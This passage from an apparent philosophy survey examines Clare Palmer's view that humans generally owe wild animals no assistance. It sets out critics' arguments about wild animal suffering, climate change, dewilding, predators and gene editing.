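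Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, points out that in a stable population only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood on average. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs, about two of the young will reach adulthood. Many of the rest starve, and predators eat many others alive. Horta argues that such short lives contain almost no enjoyment and a great deal of pain, so suffering vastly outweighs happiness in nature. He compares the wild to a permanent humanitarian catastrophe. In an earlier paper, *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010), he argued that only a speciesist could deny that we should try to intervene.

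In his 2013 paper, Horta replies to *Zoopolis* (2011), in which Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that wild animals form sovereign communities whose independence we should usually respect. Horta does not discuss Palmer's argument and cites her book only once, in a list of works on helping wild animals. He endorses Donaldson and Kymlicka's refutation of the claim that we have no duty to help.

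Horta's criticism of sovereignty applies to Palmer's remark that wild animals live in something like "sovereign" communities. He argues that many animals live alone or in groups that make no collective decisions, and that a community in which nearly all the young die is hardly coping on its own. But Palmer offered the remark only as an illustration, and her argument does not depend on it.

Horta adds a much larger estimate of how much wild animals suffer. If he is right, Palmer's view permits us to ignore most of the suffering in the world. This makes her view harder to accept, but Palmer never denied that wild animals suffer badly, and the kind of duty she recognizes depends on our history with the animals, not on how many of them suffer.

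The charge of speciesism does not settle the matter either, because Palmer appeals to relationships, not species. The charge would be fair if she held that we must save humans who had no relationship with us but denied that we must help animals in the same position. This is why the cases of the Venusians and the people left out by button B matter so much.

Faria uses the scale of the suffering to argue for a duty. Many non-consequentialists think that substantial sacrifice for others is usually beyond the call of duty, but they make an exception for catastrophes. If life in the wild is a catastrophe, the exception should apply. This argument is more troubling for Hedberg than for Palmer, because he already accepts a weak duty to help when need is great and the sacrifice is minimal. If almost every young animal is in great need, this duty is limited only by how much sacrifice helping requires.

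Heather Browning and Walter Veit, in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), challenged the main evidence that suffering dominates wild animals' lives and argued that these lives may often be much better than people assume. Their main point was that we need ways to measure welfare in the wild, and that until we have them people are largely relying on intuition. They did not claim to have shown that most wild animals are happy. Counting deaths is not enough to estimate suffering, since an egg eaten before it can feel anything has not suffered. Many of the animals in Horta's count are fish and reptiles, which Palmer's book set aside as uncertain cases.

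Jalagania looks for a duty to wild animals that Palmer could accept on her own terms. He argues that anyone who profits from a wild animal owes it a fair share of the proceeds. Suppose a photographer has earned about $50 by selling pictures of a fox, and the fox is now starving. The photographer has only $50 left, and his dog is hungry too. Jalagania thinks the photographer should feed the fox rather than the dog, because the money is the fox's share. Palmer could reject this argument because the fox is no worse off for having its picture taken.

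### Where the intuition comes from

The other objections concern what Palmer's theory implies, but Jalagania (2021) also questions the intuition that the book opens with. *Wild Animal Suffering and the Laissez-Faire Intuition* argues that we should not trust this intuition, because outside influences overpower people's real moral judgments about wild animals.

One influence is not knowing how to help. The tourists at the Mara River may have believed they ought to save the wildebeest if they could, but seen no way to turn a herd or pull a panicking animal out of the water. Jalagania quotes Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who reviewed Palmer's book and suspected the intuition might be "a rationalization growing out of not knowing how to proceed".

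Another influence is the authority of naturalists and film-makers. The broadcaster David Attenborough has described watching a baby elephant die of thirst several days' walk from water. He said a bucket of water would only have prolonged its death, and that tragedy is part of life. Jalagania thinks such warnings discourage people from helping even when help would work.

He also points out that many people object when others leave wild animals to suffer. Some were furious with photographers who did not feed a starving polar bear, and with a film crew that did not stop walruses from falling off a cliff. People often work desperately to save stranded sea animals and criticize those who refuse to join in. These examples show that the intuition is less universal than Palmer's two opening stories suggest. But the bear and walrus cases are not clear counterexamples, because viewers may have blamed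 climate change for the animals' plight, in which case Palmer could agree that somebody owed them help. A survey about easy, effective help for animals with purely natural problems would be better evidence.

Palmer's argument might hold even if Jalagania is right about the psychology. Her argument from history does not start from the intuition, though he reads her as taking it for granted. What Nozick's islanders owe each other, for example, does not depend on anyone's intuitions about wildebeest.

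The debunking argument does more to weaken Palmer's further premise that without a special relation there is no duty to assist. This premise seems implausible when applied to a child drowning in a pond. Part of its appeal is that it implies, as many people expect, that we have no duty to assist wild animals. If they expect this only because they don't know how to help, or because experts have told them not to try, their expectation gives us little reason to accept the premise.

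A 2015 reply to Palmer proposed voluntarism as a rival explanation of why we owe more to domesticated animals. On this view, people acquire special obligations only by consenting to them in some way. Someone who buys a puppy agrees, at least implicitly, to look after it, while almost nobody agrees to look after a wild deer. The account fits adoptive parents well, who owe a child special care although they did not bring the child into existence. It conflicts with Palmer's claim that most people have special obligations to domesticated animals because they benefit from domestication. Under voluntarism, a person who has never kept an animal would have no special obligation to a neglected horse.

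Voluntarism avoids the problem of spreading responsibility across whole societies, but it has trouble explaining duties that arise from harm. A driver who injures a deer has not consented to help it, yet most people, including Palmer and Jalagania, think that harming someone can create a special duty to put things right. The passer-by at the pond has not consented to help the child either. A voluntarist who thinks the passer-by must save the child needs a general duty to assist, and must then explain why that duty does not extend to the wildebeest.

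## Human power and the shrinking wild, 2013 to 2026

Whether people have a weak duty to help wild animals or none at all makes little difference to a hiker who cannot cure a sick deer. It matters more to a wildlife agency that can treat a whole herd, and it would matter a great deal to a society that could edit the genes of wild species. As human power grows, helping wild animals becomes easier, and fewer of them live unaffected by people.

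### A vaccine that gets cheaper

Suppose a natural disease will kill 750 of 1,000 mountain sheep unless a wildlife agency vaccinates them. The vaccine always works and has no side effects, and the surviving sheep will find enough to eat. Nobody can tell which sheep would die, so the agency has to vaccinate the whole herd. At $500 a head this costs $500,000, or about $667 for each sheep saved. Some years later the price has fallen to $1 a head, so the agency could save the same number of sheep for $1,000, or about $1.33 each.

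On the no-contact version, the agency may vaccinate the sheep at either price and does nothing wrong if it lets them die. The price is irrelevant because Palmer never denied the duty on grounds of cost. On Hedberg's Gradient View, the price matters because the weak duty typically applies only when helping is a minimal burden. The sheep need help equally at both prices, but $500,000 is a lot for a small agency and $1,000 is not, so the agency has a duty to vaccinate only at the lower price.

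It isn't obvious how to measure the burden, though. A country with five million taxpayers could cover the higher price if each paid 10 cents, but it would have other herds and other diseases to consider, and the payments would soon add up.

If farm sheep carried the disease into the mountains, the wild sheep would suffer exactly as before, but people would have made 750 of them worse off. On the no-contact version, someone would probably have a duty to help them, and at $1 a head would have hardly any excuse not to. The duty might hold even at $500, since we usually expect people to spend more on repairing damage they caused than on helping strangers. The farmer is the obvious person to pay, but by Palmer's reasoning about squirrels and cars, people who eat lamb are also partly responsible.

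Without a vaccine, the source of the disease could also affect whether people may kill some of the herd to save the rest. Hettinger notes that Palmer, in her book, allows people to kill some infected elk to stop the spread of a deadly disease that humans introduced. When the disease is natural, people have no duty to help the herd, so there is no such duty to weigh against their duty not to harm the animals they would kill.

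Many real cases have mixed causes. Suppose the disease would have killed 300 sheep anyway, and a warmer climate raises the toll to 750. People have then harmed 450 sheep, but nobody can say which ones, and the only way to help them is to vaccinate the herd.

### How many animals are still wild?

Palmer recognized this problem in 2015. If climate change creates special obligations, she wrote, then "most sentient animals have been drawn into relations with humans" that generate duties to help. She did not think this undermined the contextual view, because the theory would stay the same. More animals would meet its conditions, so people would have more duties.

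Palmer expected duties arising from climate change to be weaker than duties to domesticated animals. Breeders deliberately produce dependent animals and can predict the result, whereas the effects of climate change on animals are less intentional and harder to identify. Some vulnerable animals will move or die out, and the animals that replace them may need no help. In other cases, help would be pointless because the climate has changed too much for it to work.

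Some animals will do well in a warmer world. In *Climate Change and Wild Animals* (2024), Palmer mentions nine-banded armadillos, which are spreading north into Illinois. An armadillo that thrives there has no claim to help under the no-contact version. But the Bramble Cay melomys, a rodent that lived on a low coral island off Australia, appears to be the first mammal species that climate change has driven to extinction. Unusually high tides seem to have drowned the last of them.

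In the same paper, Palmer sets out an argument from justice that resembles her own theory. The argument is that people can foresee the harm that burning fossil fuels does to animals, have less harmful alternatives, and receive all the benefits while wild animals bear heavy burdens. She compares it with two other arguments, one based on the value of species and one on total welfare, without choosing between them. She suggests that helping wildlife adapt would generally be a job for wildlife agencies and charities. This partly answers the question she left open about the feral cat, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the work.

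All three approaches can support some projects. In Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, the shallow lagoons where endangered tapirs drink are drying up, and the conservation charity WWF has proposed artificial water sources. Tapirs eat plants, so helping them is unlikely to hurt other animals. Polar bears, which may starve when the sea ice forms late, are a harder case. Someone concerned with justice has a reason to feed them because people helped cause the problem, but a consequentialist would also have to count the seals that the surviving bears would kill.

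Hettinger worries that Palmer's concessions could commit her to providing food, medical care and birth control for most sentient wild animals. He also points out that she limits these duties partly by appealing to what people cannot trace or repair. Such limits are contingent, like the arguments from ignorance she rejected, and will weaken as knowledge improves. This seems right, though even perfect knowledge would not commit her to helping an animal that people had never harmed or made vulnerable.

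Josh Milburn, a philosopher who shares much of Palmer's approach, argues in *Welcoming, Wild Animals, and Obligations to Assist* (2021) that people acquire obligations to wild animals they have deliberately encouraged, such as ducks for which they dug a pond, even if they haven't harmed them. Similarly, suppose a landowner invites people to settle on her campsite, and some sell their homes and move in before she decides to turn the site into a lake. She owes them more than she owes campers who came without her knowledge, even if both groups now depend on her land. City rats have a weaker claim than the ducks because hardly anyone invited them.

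Milburn thinks it matters little that animals do not understand invitations in the way campers do. Someone who puts out toys for dogs on a lawn treated with dangerous pesticide wrongs the dogs, regardless of how the dogs understand the gesture.

Milburn's argument can count against returning land to the wild. Corncrakes have traditionally thrived on British farmland. If people moved crop-growing indoors, they could let the old fields go wild, but corncrakes might have nowhere else to live. Milburn suggests that people would then have some reason to maintain land that looked like a working farm, mainly for the birds. He calls this "dewilding". Other considerations could outweigh this reason. He also does not think putting out seed commits anyone to caring for a garden bird for life.

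Palmer could accept part of this. If pigeons have come to rely on people for food, then people have made them dependent, and on her view that can create a duty. But under the no-contact version, we do not have a duty to animals merely because we welcomed them, especially if they are better off for it.

Gary O'Brien makes a broader argument in *On Our Moral Entanglements with Wild Animals* (2023). Milburn holds that humanity collectively owes care to domesticated animals because it domesticated them. O'Brien replies that if we inherit responsibility for domestication, we should also inherit responsibility for what our ancestors did to wild animals. Prehistoric people probably hunted many large plant-eaters to extinction, which may have made room for far more small animals with short, bad lives. Later settlers brought new predators and competitors to other continents. In 1859 a landowner imported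 13 wild rabbits to Australia, which now has about 200 million. Feral cats there kill an estimated 1.5 billion native animals a year. People have also converted about half of the world's habitable land to farming.

We cannot give most of this land back without displacing people, so O'Brien proposes making reparations by reducing wild animals' suffering from natural causes. This would greatly extend the duty to help. People might owe the mountain sheep a vaccine even against a natural disease, as compensation for land taken from the sheep's ancestors.

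O'Brien admits that the argument about prehistoric extinctions is highly speculative. Palmer's definition of harm raises a deeper problem, because on that definition an animal has not been harmed if it would have suffered just as much without human interference. O'Brien holds that people are responsible for prey killed by dingoes, which people brought to Australia, even though the thylacine, an extinct marsupial predator, would have killed prey there anyway. An Australian rabbit alive today would never have existed if nobody had imported its ancestors, so the import did not make it worse off. The same is true of many animals whose ancestors lost their habitat long ago, because different animals would have met and bred if the habitat had survived.

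This reply does not settle the matter, because a pug would not have existed without human breeding either, yet Palmer thinks people owe care to dependent animals they create. She would have to say that wild rabbits differ from pugs because they can look after themselves, which is true of many rabbits but not all.

Milburn replies to O'Brien that the continuing process of domestication matters more morally than its ancient beginnings, and he doubts that the human species is the kind of group that can bear responsibility. Even if he is right, people have also done a great deal of harm to wild animals recently. British drivers, for example, kill over 300,000 hedgehogs a year, according to an estimate O'Brien cites. So Palmer's premises could require people to help very large numbers of wild animals, though not necessarily all of them.

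Helping predators could create further duties. If a rescue centre heals a wolf and releases it, Milburn thinks the centre may share responsibility for the deer the wolf later kills. Palmer examined his criteria in *Human Responsibility for Predation* (2023) and stressed how hard it is to decide when a person's responsibility for a kill is great enough to violate the prey's rights. If responsibility is understood broadly, anyone who fed a starving polar bear to make up for climate change might then owe something to the seals it later killed.

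### What people may do to nature

Palmer's view gives an agency that has no duty to help wild animals considerable freedom to help them anyway. That freedom may extend to eliminating predators and redesigning nature. MacClellan calls this the "supererogation problem", after the term for good acts that go beyond duty. He blames the theory of value that Palmer shares with utilitarians, rather than her theory of duty. If only animals' welfare counted for or against such a project, replacing nature with something less painful could seem generous.

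Palmer's duty not to harm rules out some of the most obvious methods. Shooting wolves harms them, and so does removing their prey. The benefit to deer does not offset this harm, because Palmer is not trying to minimize total harm. Removing the wolves could also let the deer multiply until some starved, and the people responsible would then have harmed deer too.

Other methods are harder to rule out. *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (Sandler and Palmer, 2025) describes proposals to alter predators genetically so that they no longer hunt, while using fertility control to keep their former prey from becoming too numerous. Suppose scientists altered a few lions, and several generations later all lions ate plants and lived well. The project would not have made these later lions worse off, because without it different lions would have been born.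 If the scientists also harmed no animal along the way, nothing in the no-contact version seems to forbid the project.

Eradicating a parasite such as the New World screwworm, which causes extensive suffering among wild animals, could be simpler still. If the screwworm itself cannot suffer, people could eliminate it without harming it in Palmer's sense. Palmer co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* on the ethics of deliberately making species extinct by modifying their genomes.

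MacClellan's objection therefore holds for methods that would not make any animal worse off. Palmer's remark that we have no reason to reshape nature does not answer it, because people are permitted to do many things that they have no moral reason to do.

Hettinger avoids it by giving weight to nature's independence from people. In his view, something is natural to the extent that humans have not influenced it. Naturalness can return, as when an old mining road in the Rocky Mountains gradually disappears. He thinks it has become more valuable as human influence has spread, and that respecting it shows proper humility. Animal suffering still gives people a reason to help, but he thinks naturalness usually outweighs that reason when the intervention is large. He can therefore oppose turning lions into plant-eaters even if doing so harms no lion.

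This position has a drawback when people caused the suffering. Hettinger considers a herd with a disease that humans introduced, curable only by capturing the animals and giving them drug-releasing implants. Palmer's view would require the treatment, but respect for independent nature would count against it because it adds human influence. If livestock had infected the mountain sheep, the same respect would give people a reason to withhold a cure for a disease they had brought. Hettinger accepts that people have a duty to make amends but thinks it must be weighed against the loss of naturalness.

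It can also be hard to tell which choice leaves nature more independent. Palmer argued in 2016 that genetically adapting pikas (small mountain mammals related to rabbits) to a warmer climate "smears human intention out over the entire landscape". Hettinger, who quotes the line, replies that letting climate change wipe out the pikas could be a greater human influence than rescuing them.

### Gene editing and the value of wildness

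Kyle Johannsen's *Wild Animal Ethics* defends large interventions as a duty of beneficence. Johannsen argues that most wild animals have miserable lives and that naturalness has no intrinsic value. Sandler and Palmer report that he thinks people have a collective duty to help through measures such as vaccination and gene editing that spreads beneficial traits. One proposal is to alter species that produce huge numbers of young so that they have fewer. This would reduce the early deaths at the centre of Horta's argument, because fewer animals would be born only to starve or be eaten. Vaccinating young fish would do little good if most of them were going to die in these ways anyway.

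Palmer (2021), in *The Value of Wild Nature*, disputes both of Johannsen's main claims. She argues that he needs much more evidence to show that most wild animals' lives are terrible, and that he mischaracterizes the value of wildness and underestimates its importance. She thinks that protecting wildness conflicts with reducing suffering, and that Johannsen has to take such conflicts seriously if he wants democratic support for changing nature on a large scale. She does not claim that wildness always outweighs suffering.

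This reply goes beyond the no-contact version by relying on the value of wildness. The two are compatible, since Palmer had said in 2015 that other arguments might support similar conclusions. The value of wildness also gives her a better answer to MacClellan, because it is a reason not to redesign nature even where doing so would harm no animal. But this reason can be outweighed, so she has not shown that gene editing would always be wrong.

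In 2025 Palmer and the philosopher Ronald Sandler reviewed the wider debate for conservationists. They say they do not argue for or against any view. They suggest that if relationships affect what we owe animals, as Palmer's book and some other accounts hold, people may owe wild animals only restraint "or weak beneficence". This summarizes a range of positions, so it does not show that Palmer has accepted a weak duty to help.

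Sandler and Palmer discuss the criticism that redesigning nature would be a form of domination. A small and probably affluent group of people would decide what was best for wild animals and remake the world accordingly. This is a serious objection to altering whole species, but a much weaker one to vaccinating sheep, since vets make decisions for animals all the time and few people object.

Tractability is a problem even for modest projects, because helping some animals in an ecosystem often hurts others. The survivors of a disease, for example, may compete with their neighbours for food. The example of the mountain sheep avoids this only by assuming that there is enough food for all of them. Supporters of intervention reply that people would need to change whole ecosystems. But Sandler and Palmer observe that it is then unclear how people could proceed in small steps, and that the result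 might be less like an ecosystem than a large zoo that kept animals from interacting.

Other critics object to treating welfare as the only thing that matters in nature. Biodiversity, beauty and cultural ties to a landscape may matter too, and managing land solely for welfare could destroy much of what people value in it. Sandler and Palmer also consider three premises: wild lives are very bad, people cannot improve them, and welfare takes priority over everything else. If someone accepts all three, it would seem best to have fewer wild animals, and the massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would look like a good thing. Like Sagoff's heated dens, this conclusion is meant to be absurd. It is uncomfortable for anyone who accepts the premises, but it does not threaten Palmer's own theory, which does not tell people to minimize suffering.

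Tristan Katz thinks people can recognize a duty to help without ignoring these risks. Katz's doctoral thesis at the University of Fribourg, *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management* (2025), starts from four principles that people with different moral theories can share: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Katz argues that the most plausible way of interpreting and weighing them supports a duty to reduce wild animal suffering. Palmer could accept all four and still deny that beneficence creates duties to animals with whom we have no relevant relationship, so the argument is unlikely to persuade her unless Katz can show that it does.

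In the thesis, Katz is more cautious about what wildlife managers should do now. Katz argues that severe suffering makes the problem urgent, which weakens the usual case for waiting. But an intervention may change nature irreversibly and prevent people from using better methods later. Katz therefore favours measures whose risks are low relative to their benefits, and argues that managers can pursue some of them alongside conservation goals. By this standard, vaccinating the sheep is a much better first step than editing their genes. The agency can stop vaccinating if something goes wrong, but it might never be able to remove an edited gene that had spread through the wild population.
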